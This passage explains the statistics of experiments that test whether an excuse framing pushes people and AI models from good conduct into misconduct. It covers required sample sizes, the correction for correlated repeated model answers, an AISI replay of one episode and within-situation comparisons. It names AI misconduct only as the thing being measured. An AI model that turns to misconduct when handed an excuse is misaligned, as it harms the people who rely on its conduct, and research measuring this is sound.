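A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 independent cases per version would be enough, or 1,170 for all three. Researchers would need about twice as many cases in each version to show that an excuse's effect differs by 10 points between people and models, because the estimates of both effects are uncertain.

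In a human study, 390 cases means 390 different people, spread over many situations so that the result doesn't depend on one story. A model can answer the same situation many times, but those answers tend to be alike, so each new one adds less information than the last. The usual correction divides the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per situation and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same situation.

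With 39 situations, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same situation, the 390 answers carry as much information as about 71 independent ones (390 / 5.5). That is enough to detect a difference of about 23 points, but not one of 10. The AISI replay is the extreme case, because all 225 runs of each model resumed from the same point in the same episode. More runs would only have given a more precise answer about that episode.

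One advantage of testing models is that each situation can serve as its own comparison. A person who read all three versions would notice what had changed, as the athletes in the doping experiment probably did, but a fresh copy of a model has no memory of the other versions. If an excuse turned good conduct into misconduct in 15 percent of situations and did the reverse in 5 percent, about 155 situations would be enough to detect the effect.
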